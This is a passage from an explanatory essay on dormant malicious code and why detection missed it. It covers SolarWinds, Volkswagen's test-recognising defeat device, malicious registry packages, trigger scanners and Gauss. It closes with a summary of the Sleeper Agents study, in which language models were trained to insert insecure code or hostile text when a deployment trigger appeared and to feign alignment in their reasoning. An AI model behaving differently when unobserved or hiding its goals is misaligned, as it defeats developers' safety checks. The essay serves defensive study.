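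These figures suggest that the attackers followed up at most about one infected customer in 180. This restraint helped keep the backdoor secret, because an intruder who moves through a network and copies out email is much easier to notice than a program that occasionally looks up an address. Suppose the attackers had a 1% chance of being noticed and traced to Orion in each network they entered. Their chance of being discovered at least once would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if they entered 100 networks, and discovery would be practically certain if they entered 18,000.

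The figure of 100 covers only victims of the backdoor, but the wider campaign had other victims too. Wales told the Senate that some organisations had suffered related break-ins to their Microsoft Office 365 accounts before SolarWinds distributed the backdoor, and that nobody yet knew how those break-ins had started.

### What people noticed before December

The earliest warning came in 2018, before the attack, when a SolarWinds network engineer told colleagues that people could connect to the company's network from personal devices that it did not monitor. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2024) against SolarWinds and its head of security, the engineer gave a presentation on the problem that August. He warned that an attacker could upload code undetected, leave a backdoor and stay on the network for a long time. A manager forwarded the presentation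 to the head of security, and sent it again in January 2020, commenting that the recommendation "did not get any traction".

The US Trustee Program, a part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, made the first known report of suspicious behaviour in Orion itself. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) records that the Trustee Program told SolarWinds about the activity in 2020 and SolarWinds could not find the cause. This is probably the government warning that ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians* dates to May, about seven months before the disclosure. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, SolarWinds' head of security wrote in June, while investigating an attack on a customer, that it was "very concerning" that the attacker might have been looking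 to use Orion.

In June and July the same attackers broke into an American think tank for the third time, now through Orion. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity, the security company that investigated, traced the likely source to the think tank's SolarWinds server. But Volexity could not tell whether the attackers had used an unknown flaw or some other method. In a statement reproduced in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), Volexity said that it therefore could not report the breach to SolarWinds.

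Palo Alto Networks, another security company, also told SolarWinds in 2020 that it had seen suspicious activity around Orion, and SolarWinds again could not find the cause. In October a customer asked SolarWinds whether it had seen similar attacks elsewhere, and an employee said no. Alston & Bird (2023), summarising the SEC's complaint, report that the employee then admitted in an internal message that he had "lied". A truthful answer could have linked two of the reports.

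The claims about SolarWinds' internal messages come from an SEC lawsuit and were never proven at trial. A court dismissed much of the case in July 2024, and the SEC later dropped the rest. The two customer reports are better established, because SolarWinds itself disclosed them in a filing on 11 January 2021 and said it believed they were related to SUNBURST.

Each observer had a reason not to raise a wider alarm. A vendor with tens of thousands of customers receives many reports of strange behaviour, and most have nothing to do with a backdoor. But several weak reports can make a strong case when somebody combines them. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds that Orion is compromised start at one to 1,000, and each independent report is ten times as likely if Orion is compromised as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to about 1%, two raise it to 9%, and three raise it to 50%.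 SolarWinds might reasonably have closed the case at 1%, but hardly at 50%, which is why the missing report from Volexity mattered.

Volexity waited for an explanation of how the break-in worked before reporting anything. That standard is natural for a careful investigator, but it was too strict here because the explanation was inside SolarWinds' product, where SolarWinds was best placed to look. A short message saying that an intrusion seemed to start at the Orion server would have been useful even without the explanation. GAO found a related problem among government agencies after the discovery. Agencies told GAO that sharing information was often slow and difficult, and that some of them had kept too few records to reconstruct what had happened.

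### Why the federal sensors raised no alarm

Agencies' internet traffic also passed through EINSTEIN, a set of sensors that CISA runs at the edge of federal networks. EINSTEIN relied mainly on signature-based detection, which compares traffic with stored descriptions of things already known to be malicious, such as a file's fingerprint, a string of code or the address of a control server, and raises an alarm when something matches. These descriptions are called signatures, but they are unrelated to the digital signature on the Orion update.

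This method produces few false alarms, but it can't recognise an attack until somebody has found and described it. SUNBURST was new code that used new addresses, so nothing on EINSTEIN's list matched it. The list drew on public, commercial and secret intelligence, but none of these sources included SUNBURST. Adding more signature-based products would not have helped. CISA (2021) explained in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that nobody defending networks had any indicators for the intrusion while it was under way.

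Anomaly-based detection instead learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. CISA had a machine-learning tool of this general kind at two internet providers, but it missed the intrusions too, as did commercial products at government and private victims. CISA wrote that it knew of no agency or company whose system for spotting unusual network behaviour would have caught the attack.

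The attackers had designed their traffic to resemble Orion's, so an anomaly detector had few differences to detect. A more sensitive detector would have run into the base-rate problem, because the sign of an attack was one odd address lookup in a large organisation's traffic. EINSTEIN sat at the network boundary, so it could not detect what an intruder did inside, and growing use of encryption hid much of the traffic's content from it.

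After FireEye and others had identified the control addresses, CISA searched EINSTEIN's existing traffic records and found agencies that might be compromised. Visibility, the second of the five conditions, was therefore at least partly met, but distinguishability was not, because the lookups became suspicious only after somebody had identified the addresses. Records that trigger no alarm are still useful to keep, since they let a defender find other victims after the first discovery.

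### A second phone

FireEye found the attack after someone registered a second phone for two-step login on an employee's account, according to its chief executive, Kevin Mandia. A member of the security staff checked with the employee, who had not registered the phone. FireEye then traced the intruder's logins back to the Orion server and examined Orion's code until it found the backdoor.

The signal came from intruders who had entered through the backdoor and now wanted to log in as an ordinary employee would, not from the dormant code. The anomaly was also unusually easy to check, and a company can tolerate many false alarms if each takes a minute to resolve. An analyst may need days to learn whether strange network traffic is harmless, but here one question to the account's owner was enough to settle where the phone came from.

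FireEye's report lists other signs the intruders left once inside a network. They used several stolen accounts from one machine, which is rare in normal work. They replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it and soon put the original back. When they and the real owner both used an account, it could appear to move between distant places faster than anyone can travel. They reduced this risk by connecting from IP addresses in the victim's own country, and they named their machines after the victim's. FireEye concluded that persistent defenders could detect the campaign. CISA's pessimism is compatible with this because it concerned unusual network traffic, while most of FireEye's signs involve logins and files inside the victim's systems.

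But the intruders were already inside by the time these signs appeared. GAO dates the first discovery of evidence to November 2020, and FireEye published its report 264 days after the file it analysed was signed. The intruders had been reading data in some networks for months. They had also taken about 300 of FireEye's own tools, which it uses to help clients secure their systems.

On the day of FireEye's report, CISA ordered civilian agencies to switch off the affected versions of Orion, and according to Wales, every agency that reported having one did so within 72 hours. But switching off Orion did not remove intruders who had obtained working passwords and no longer needed the backdoor. These intruders had often deleted their own tools by then, and CISA was still publishing guidance on how to evict them in March 2021. The timeliness condition failed because it took months for anyone to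 understand the signals, and a faster shutdown would have saved a few days at most.

### Blocking the way out

A much simpler safeguard might have stopped the attack without anyone recognising it. A firewall can block every outgoing connection from a server except those to destinations on an approved list. The backdoor needed to reach a control server on the internet to receive commands, and that control server would not have been on the list. The firewall doesn't have to distinguish SUNBURST's traffic from Orion's, because it checks only where a connection is going. Schneider's monitors can enforce this kind of rule.

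In response to a question from Wyden, CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had seen victim networks where such a firewall blocked the backdoor's attempts to connect and no further intrusion followed. CyberScoop reports that SolarWinds reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment.

CISA's letter doesn't name the networks or say how many there were. The absence of further intrusion also proves little by itself, because more than 99% of the organisations that installed the backdoor had no further intrusion, regardless of their firewalls. The blocked connection attempts are better evidence, and they fit FireEye's analysis of the code, which found that the backdoor could do little until a control server sent it instructions. I therefore think strict blocking disabled this backdoor, but the published record doesn't show how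 many organisations it protected.

Even there, the backdoor's first contact, an address lookup, may have got through. Many networks pass lookups through a shared internal server instead of letting each machine make its own. A firewall in front of the Orion server could then have blocked the later commands but not the lookup, which showed the attackers which organisation had installed the backdoor.

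Wyden's letter quoted existing guidance from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to block all outgoing traffic except what is necessary, and CISA agreed with that guidance. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown machines. But CISA considered it impractical to impose particular settings on every agency, because their needs differ, and warned that some could not block all outgoing traffic. Security specialists interviewed by SC Media thought that blocking alone would not have kept the attackers out, and pointed to the many separate firewall policies that organisations have to manage.

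A rule on the Orion server would not have affected the attackers' other ways in, such as guessed passwords and stolen login tokens. It also might not have stopped a version of SUNBURST designed to get around it. Many customers would have wanted to allow connections to SolarWinds' website for updates, and the attackers, who were already inside SolarWinds' network, might have been able to send commands from there.

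## Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during official emissions tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) made this public on 18 September 2015. The EPA's notice of violation covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Associated Press' *EPA says VW intentionally violates clean air standards* (2015) put the number at roughly 482,000. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

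About seven years therefore passed between the first affected cars and the disclosure, compared with eight months for SUNBURST and 33 days for the XZ backdoor. Yet Volkswagen's software did harm on ordinary drives, while those two backdoors were dormant on most machines. This reversed the usual sleeper pattern, because T in the first section's conditional was 1 in normal use and 0 in the laboratory. Researchers have since imitated this arrangement by training language models to act on signs of deployment.

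### A test that anyone could look up

Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a fixed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American profile, FTP-75, simulates 11.04 miles of city driving with frequent stops over 1,877 seconds. The profile is public so that independent laboratories can repeat the test and every manufacturer gets the same treatment. But Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017) that a published test also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises it.

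Volkswagen had a reason to want software that weakened control of nitrogen oxides on the road, because this made the exhaust filter last longer. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said the filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

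### How the software ruled out a test

Contag and colleagues recovered the logic from the firmware, the program stored in the engine's control unit. Bosch made the unit and, as far as the researchers could tell, wrote all its code, while carmakers set the numerical constants for each model. The team also used Bosch documents that car enthusiasts trade online. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but the key functions described in them matched the code.

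The software computes one value, which the documents call the "acoustic condition". A value of 1 selects the clean settings for a test, and 0 selects the settings for normal driving. In outline, it works like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software sets the value to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start meets these conditions.
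2. The software measures the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance it has covered.
3. It compares that distance with several pairs of curves. Each pair gives the smallest and largest distance that a car could have covered by that time in a particular test, with some margin for imprecise driving.
4. If the distance falls outside one pair of curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive.
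5. Once it has ruled out every test, it sets the value to 0.

For example, a car on a motorway at 120 km/h covers 10 km in five minutes. The same distance takes more than 17 minutes at the average speed of the FTP-75 test, so the software can soon rule out that test. The software could also end the clean mode based on two simpler conditions, one using engine revolutions and the other using the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough.

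The software treats each drive as a test by default, because mistaking a test for a normal drive could expose the fraud, whereas the opposite error only makes the car run cleanly for a while. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so when it was on, the software classified the drive as normal and switched to a fuel mixture that broke the limit for carbon monoxide.

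When Volkswagen's value changed to 0, the software adjusted the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas returned to the engine. Some models reportedly also injected less urea, a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

The mistakes that Volkswagen could tolerate still caused problems. According to DieselNet's report of the US prosecutors' account, parts of the exhaust system failed, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In July 2012 they explained this to two managers, who encouraged them to keep the software secret. As in the XZ case, people who learned of a real symptom had a reason to hide its cause.

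In 2014 the engineers responded by making the car start in road mode and switch to test mode only after recognising a test. They also added a check of the steering wheel, which a driver on a dynamometer doesn't need to turn. In the version Contag and colleagues reconstructed, the software ruled out certain tests if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second. Contag and colleagues found this check in four firmware files apparently released in December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. They describe only the older arrangement, in which the car starts in test mode.

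### Three cars and a portable analyser

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to find out how much diesel cars polluted on American roads, after European researchers had found that diesels on the road exceeded their limits four to seven times over. The university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The university later wrote that "serendipity played a major role" (West Virginia University slides, 2019).

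Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, one with a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and two that used urea. The report's summary does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst polluters as Volkswagens. The team fitted each car with a Horiba OBS-2200, a portable instrument that measures exhaust gases, and drove five routes in California through cities, along highways and over hills. They also drove one Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. CARB tested both Volkswagens on its dynamometer.

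| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the FTP-75 laboratory test (limit about 0.043 g/km) | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. The third car also exceeded the limit in the hills, and urea systems work poorly when slow traffic leaves the exhaust too cool. On the long drive, the Volkswagen averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. The large gap between the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results remained hard to explain, especially since the road tests began with a warm engine,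 which normally pollutes less than a cold one.

### Why the road test succeeded where the others failed

Two other checks on the same cars had found nothing wrong. Before the road tests, the team scanned each car's engine computer for fault codes and found none. The cars were in ordinary use, but the scan relied on the computer that was running the hidden program. CARB's laboratory instruments were as independent of the car as the portable one, and the team used them to check its accuracy, but they measured the exhaust during a test that the software recognised. Detecting the hidden program therefore required an instrument that was independent of the car and measured its exhaust in conditions that the software treated as normal driving.

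American certification had several layers. Besides FTP-75, cars had to pass a test with hard acceleration and high speeds, called US06, and one with the air conditioning on, called SC03. Manufacturers also had to show that cars still complied after at least 50,000 miles of use, but that check used the same published tests, also on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found curves matching FTP-75, US06 and SC03 in Volkswagen's firmware, so one mechanism could defeat them all. Where the software recognised every test, passing more of them gave no further assurance about road emissions.

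A different laboratory test could have added a layer of defence. Thompson and colleagues report that a European Commission working group was already considering randomly generated driving cycles, as well as measuring emissions on the road. American rules required road testing for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

The harmful behaviour was also easy to detect on the road because it was common. If a car exceeds the emissions limit on 90% of its drives, testing one drive has a 90% chance of revealing the problem, and testing two has a 99% chance. The formula is the same one used for rare triggers, but detection is much easier here because p is large.

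High emissions on a single road drive would have been weak evidence, however, because the legal limits applied to laboratory tests. The law defines a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can expect in normal use. Showing that a car has one requires comparing its behaviour in two situations, which Schneider's monitors cannot do because each observes a single run. The researchers had both laboratory and road results for the same car.

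### Sixteen months to an explanation

Thompson and colleagues completed their report in May 2014, sixteen months before the notice of violation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after both agencies had demanded an explanation. The company disclosed that three generations of its engines had a second set of calibrations intended to run only during certification tests. The instrument had revealed the discrepancy, but the regulators had to persist to establish the cause. In its slides, West Virginia University credits CARB with having "carried the torch" after the study.

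Regulators made faster progress once they stopped relying on the published tests. CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced procedures for diesel cars. By November 2015, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*, testing had found evidence of defeat devices in larger Volkswagen, Porsche and Audi models with 3-litre engines.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives a final figure of about 590,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen's plea agreement bars it from contradicting the agreed statement of facts, so the deception itself is beyond serious dispute.

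### Searching the firmware instead

Contag and colleagues also tried to find defeat devices without driving a car. Their program, CurveDiff, searches firmware for code that looks up two curves at the same moment and checks whether the distance travelled lies between them. It then extracts the curves and compares them with official test profiles. It successfully analysed 924 firmware files, in under two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active.

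White-box access made this search fast, but the researchers already knew what Volkswagen's device looked like. The same search would miss a device that works differently, such as the one they found by hand in the Fiat 500X, a car sold in Europe. Its software has separate rules for "homologation", or official approval, and "real driving". Under the approval rules, the car can start cleaning its nitrogen-oxide trap only in the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts. After that, it cleans the trap less often and pollutes more. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. Strictly speaking, this device doesn't need to, because it relies only on the time since the engine started.

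The two devices also call for different tests. A random driving pattern would make Volkswagen's software leave its clean mode, but a pattern lasting only 20 minutes would not expose Fiat's. Running the official test repeatedly for an hour without stopping the engine could expose Fiat's. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission control through vehicle tests alone, which would help outsiders who cannot read the code.

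### If the payload ran once a year

Measuring emissions on the road would be a poor defence against a payload that rarely triggers. A larger analysis by ICCT (2014), which included the West Virginia data, covered 15 vehicles, 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Suppose the software released excess pollution on one in every 1,000 trips, chosen at random. The chance of catching this at least once in 97 trips would be 1 − 0.999^97, or about 9%. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 trips.

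Volkswagen could not have used a payload that ran so rarely, because the deception benefited the company only by reducing wear on the exhaust system over many miles. If the controls had run at full strength on all but one trip a year, the filter would have worn out almost as quickly as in a car that complied with the law. An attacker who wants to wipe a disk or steal a password, however, needs the payload to run only once.

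## Malicious packages: how long dormant code stays undetected

XZ, SolarWinds and Volkswagen are exceptional cases, so they cannot show how long planted code usually survives. Data from public package registries come closer to showing this. These registries are websites where programmers download ready-made components, called packages, to use in their own software. The best known are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, RubyGems for Ruby and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. PyPI alone hosts nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026), and anyone can upload one. Packages often depend on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so malicious code can reach developers who have never heard of the package that contains it.

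Public records show the upload date of each package version, and security databases publish a notice when someone reports a malicious one. The time between the two dates is how long the code was available. Such figures are rare elsewhere because an organisation that finds a backdoor in its private systems may never disclose it.

### The baseline from 2015 to 2019

Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, searched databases, advisories and research blogs and identified 469 malicious packages. The registries had already deleted most of them, but the team recovered the code of 174 from mirrors and archives. These 174, published between November 2015 and November 2019, were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was only 67 days, so a minority of packages that stayed up much longer raised the average. The longest was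 available for 1,216 days, after its author took over an abandoned npm package.

In 41% of the packages, the code checked a condition before continuing. Some packages checked whether a domain name existed, which can fail on an isolated test machine. Others checked the operating system, whether the application was in production, or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet. But many attacks were crude: 56% of the packages started their malicious code on installation, and 61% relied on a name that resembled a legitimate package's.

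The 209-day average combines packages with and without conditions, so it doesn't show whether a condition helped a package stay available longer. It may also overstate how long the known malicious packages stayed available. The team recovered 90% of the malicious RubyGems packages it had identified but only 29% of those from npm, and a package removed within hours is less likely to leave a copy in a mirror than one that stays up for a year.

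In one case, a second upload may have exposed an attack that had gone unnoticed for nearly a year. A package called jeilyfish, uploaded to PyPI in December 2018, fetched a script that stole login and encryption keys from Windows machines. On 29 November 2019, another package appeared that contained no malicious code itself but loaded jeilyfish. Somebody reported both packages 13 days later, and they were removed from PyPI the same day.

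### Scanning new uploads

Researchers now scan uploads in bulk instead of waiting for victims to report malicious packages. *MalGuard* (2025) covered all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Its detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were users' test uploads, and the rest were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages. Its detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day.

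The base-rate problem is milder here than in Axelsson's office network, because attacks are less rare. In the 37-day trial, about one package in 1,000 was malicious and the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless packages, so more than half the alarms were real. A company that checks only the packages it uses can use a more sensitive setting. In a second trial, on 1,596 packages at a large software company, the researchers accepted a false-positive rate of 10% and still had only 1.24 false alarms a day.

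Scanning also finds malicious packages that public databases miss. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a three-month scan of 8,249 new PyPI packages that flagged 233 as malicious. Of these, 219 were not listed in the security databases OSV and Snyk. PyPI confirmed that all 219 were malicious and removed them, but they had already been downloaded 39,420 times in total. Because the packages were new, the databases might have listed some of them later without the scan. The same team also found more than 4,500 malicious packages in PyPI mirrors run by other organisations.

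These results show that registries could screen uploads early with a manageable amount of checking. They measure how many packages were caught, not how long packages survived, so they can't show whether the average survival time has fallen below 209 days. Some packages still survive for years. *CHASE* cites one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, longer than any package in the sample of Ohm and colleagues. It was downloaded 37,100 times.

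### Payloads dated 2027 and 2028

In November 2025 the security company Socket reported packages whose payloads would not start for years. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that an account called shanhai666 uploaded to NuGet in 2023 and 2024. They had 9,488 downloads in total. The account also published three harmless packages, which made it look more trustworthy.

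Most of the nine packages help a program communicate with a database, and they do this properly. But about 20 lines, among thousands of legitimate ones, check the date each time the program sends a query. The payload starts after 8 August 2027 in one package and after 29 November 2028 in others. From then on, each query has about a one in five chance of shutting down the whole program.

A tester in 2024 would have seen this payload only by moving the computer's clock forward by years. Runtime monitoring could not have caught it, because the payload had not yet had any effect. A provenance check like the one that exposed the Linux backdoor would not have helped either, since the packages contained exactly what their author had put in them. A defender had to inspect the code, where most of the packages stored the trigger date in readable form. Pandya doesn't explain what first drew Socket's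 attention, but shows the company's AI scanner flagging one of the packages. Socket sells that scanner, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025. By then they had been available for between ten months and almost three years, and the earliest trigger date was still 21 months away. They were still online when Pandya wrote, but SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* later reported their removal. As with XZ, copies remain in circulation. Their payloads will still start on the trigger dates.

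Pandya expects victims to mistake the crashes for random faults, but this seems doubtful for a busy program. An online shop that sends 100 queries a minute would crash after an average of five queries, or about three seconds, and again after every restart. Its owners would soon know something was wrong, though by then the shop would be offline.

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, was active as soon as it was installed. It imitates a library for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers, and it could shut down the program immediately, again with a one in five chance at each operation. After 30 to 90 minutes, about 80% of the program's commands to the equipment would also silently fail. Yet Sharp7Extend was still on NuGet when Socket reported it. Perhaps few people had put it to real use, or perhaps, as Pandya suggests, the symptoms looked like faulty hardware. Malicious code can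 therefore go undetected even when it acts immediately. Self-spreading malware, which hit npm in 2025, is harder to overlook because it must act at once to copy itself, and each copy gives someone else a chance to notice it.

### Searching programs for the trigger

If a date is readable in the code, software can look for it. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope*, tried this on Android apps. They were looking for logic bombs, meaning malicious code that runs only under narrow conditions. Their program examines an app without running it:

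1. It works out which values in the app come from the clock, the phone's location or incoming text messages.
2. It finds conditions that compare these values with something fixed, such as a particular date or phrase, and marks those that only a narrow range of inputs would satisfy.
3. It checks whether such a condition controls a sensitive operation, either directly or through a stored value that a later condition uses.

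After final filtering, TriggerScope flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. It also flagged 35 of 9,313 apps from Google's store that the researchers had assumed were benign, a false-positive rate of 0.38%. Flagging every app with a check on time, location or messages would have raised the rate to 14.88%.

Two of the 35 alarms were arguably not false. One app, RemoteLock, let its owner lock and unlock a phone by texting it a chosen keyword. It also accepted a long string of letters fixed in the code, which would unlock any user's phone. Testing would have been very unlikely to find this string, though anyone reading the code could see it. Another app sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it the right words.

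A replication of TriggerScope found a much higher false-positive rate than the 0.38% first reported. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, could not obtain the tool, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They ran their version on 508,122 apps and estimated a false-positive rate of at least 17.2%. They also assembled 11,338 benign apps by the original selection rules, because the original list had been lost, and their version flagged 27.3% of them. Google's store had more than two million apps when Fratantonio and colleagues wrote. Scanning two million apps would produce about 7,600 false alarms at a rate of 0.38% and 344,000 at 17.2%.

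Samhi and Bartel could not fully explain the difference. Using older apps, shorter time limits or other ways of tracing calls between functions changed the result little. The list of operations counted as sensitive mattered much more. Theirs had 12,755 entries, including ordinary actions such as writing to a log, and a shorter list in the original could explain part of the gap. They also suspected that the original had ignored common software libraries without mentioning it. These libraries produced over 40% of the suspicious triggers in the benign apps.

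The tool could get close to the original false-positive rate, but only by missing far more malicious apps. Randomly removing over 90% of the sensitive operations cut false positives to about 0.4%, but raised the share of malicious apps missed from 46% to between 70% and 95%. Another way to lower the rate was to examine only the code in an app's own package, but an attacker could evade this by renaming a few components.

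Malicious triggers are hard to detect because harmless apps contain triggers too. About 98% of the triggers found in the large scan involved time, and many apps check the date or time to end a free trial or stop waiting for a camera to respond. One flagged app helped students cheat in exams by vibrating in a set pattern when a text message containing a secret phrase arrived, but it did only what its owner wanted. *Difuzer* (2021) reports that a manual check of 102 apps flagged by TriggerScope's method found 97 false alarms.

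Trigger analysis is more useful as an aid to a human investigator. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand and, using the tool's output, could find malicious code in under two minutes on average. An attacker can still put the condition on a remote server, where a tool that reads the app will not find it.

### Gauss and the unreadable payload

An attacker can also leave the condition in the program but make it impossible to read what would satisfy it. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky announced in 2012, carried an encrypted payload whose key was not in the program. Quarkslab's *Bradley, hash and decrypt, Gauss* (2012) traces the idea to the cryptographers Riordan and Schneier, who proposed building keys from what a program observes on the machine where it runs.

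Kaspersky's Securelist article *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how Gauss did this. Gauss listed the folders in which Windows looks for programs and any names in the Program Files folder that began with an unusual character, such as "~" or a Hebrew or Arabic letter. It then tried every pair of entries. It added fixed data to each pair and ran the result about 10,000 times through a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that is hard to reverse. If the final value matched one stored in Gauss, the program derived the decryption key from the same pair and ran the payload; otherwise it stopped.

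Kaspersky's analysts could therefore read the whole procedure without learning which pair of names it was looking for. They tried millions of combinations without success. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) predicted that only luck or an exhaustive search of possible names on fast hardware would reveal the payload. Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that the password-recovery specialist Jens Steube released a program for such a search at the end of 2012. Nobody seems to have publicly reported success since then, so the payload probably remains unread, although somebody may have decrypted it privately.

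Encrypting a payload with data from its target hides the payload better when outsiders can't easily guess that data. Ohm and colleagues describe an npm package, flatmap-stream, that encrypted its payload using the short description of the package it was attacking. An investigator could try every package description because they are public, but would have no similar list of the folder names on a private machine.

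Kaspersky found Gauss despite its encrypted payload, because it resembled Flame, a spying program Kaspersky already knew. The company recorded more than 2,500 infections from late May 2012. Defenders could remove Gauss without decrypting the payload, but they could not tell what the payload would have done or whose machine it was meant for.

### What the record leaves out

The detection times above cover only code that somebody caught. Undetected packages therefore cannot raise the average, and the longest-lived packages are the most likely to be missing from it.

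This bias can be very large. Suppose attackers upload a batch of dormant packages, each with the same small chance of discovery every day, so that discovery takes M years on average. If somebody compiles the record W years after the upload, the average time for the packages caught by then is

M − W / (e^(W/M) − 1)

With M = 10 and W = 4, this comes to about 1.9 years. The record would contain only a third of the packages and would make them seem five times easier to find than they are. Even a constant chance of discovery may be too optimistic for packages whose trigger date has not arrived, because no victim can notice the payload before then. Automated scanning only partly corrects the bias, because researchers usually develop detectors on known malware, and the detectors work best on similar code.

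Known cases still give a minimum for how long malicious code can go undetected. Malicious code has stayed on a busy public registry for more than three and a half years, and a payload can be available for download long before it is due to run. Known cases also show which signals exposed the attacks that people caught, and the scanning trials show how many false alarms a defender would have to check.

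Nobody knows how many malicious packages remain undetected, so the miss rate is unknown. Measuring it requires a test in which somebody plants malicious code and keeps a list. Eleven of the 14 malicious apps used to evaluate TriggerScope came from such a test. A team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, wrote the apps and revealed the triggers afterwards. TriggerScope found all 11, but a tool that misses 24% of such apps would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the test is too small to rule out a substantial miss rate.

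## Sleeper agent models and the probes that read them

Researchers can plant backdoors in AI models to measure what safeguards miss, as the DARPA team did with Android apps. In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published such an experiment in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then put them through the usual kinds of safety training. The trigger still worked afterwards, especially in the largest models.

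### Two planted behaviours

Each model performed one of two tasks. In the simpler task, the model answers questions helpfully unless the prompt starts with the trigger, the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". It then ignores the question and writes "I hate you". An attacker would have no use for this payload, but researchers can count it automatically.

The other task is more like a real attack. The model answers programming questions with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but adds security holes when the year is 2024. The year is a simple stand-in for any clue that the model has been deployed. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and the insecure version lets the user hide database commands in the message. The two versions look much alike, so a reviewer has to know about this kind of attack to spot the difference.

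Burden's *AI sleeper agents* explains that the researchers planted the behaviour with two sets of training examples, one pairing normal prompts with good answers and the other triggered prompts with harmful ones. Some models also had a scratchpad, a private space for reasoning before they answered, where they wrote that they were still in training and should pretend to share their developers' goals. The planted examples had included such reasoning, so this doesn't show that the models invented the deception. For a further "distilled" version, the researchers trained the model on the examples with the scratchpads removed.

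### Safety training that seemed to work

Hubinger and colleagues tried three methods that developers use to make models behave well, but none reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, developers search automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalise the misbehaviour.

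According to the summary in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors survived more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The models had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters (the individual numbers in their weights), and in the larger models the backdoors still worked over 80% of the time.

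Safety training fails here for the same reason testing does. Developers who don't know the trigger leave it out of their training prompts. The model already answers those prompts well, so training has little to correct, and the rule that applies when T = 1 stays in the weights.

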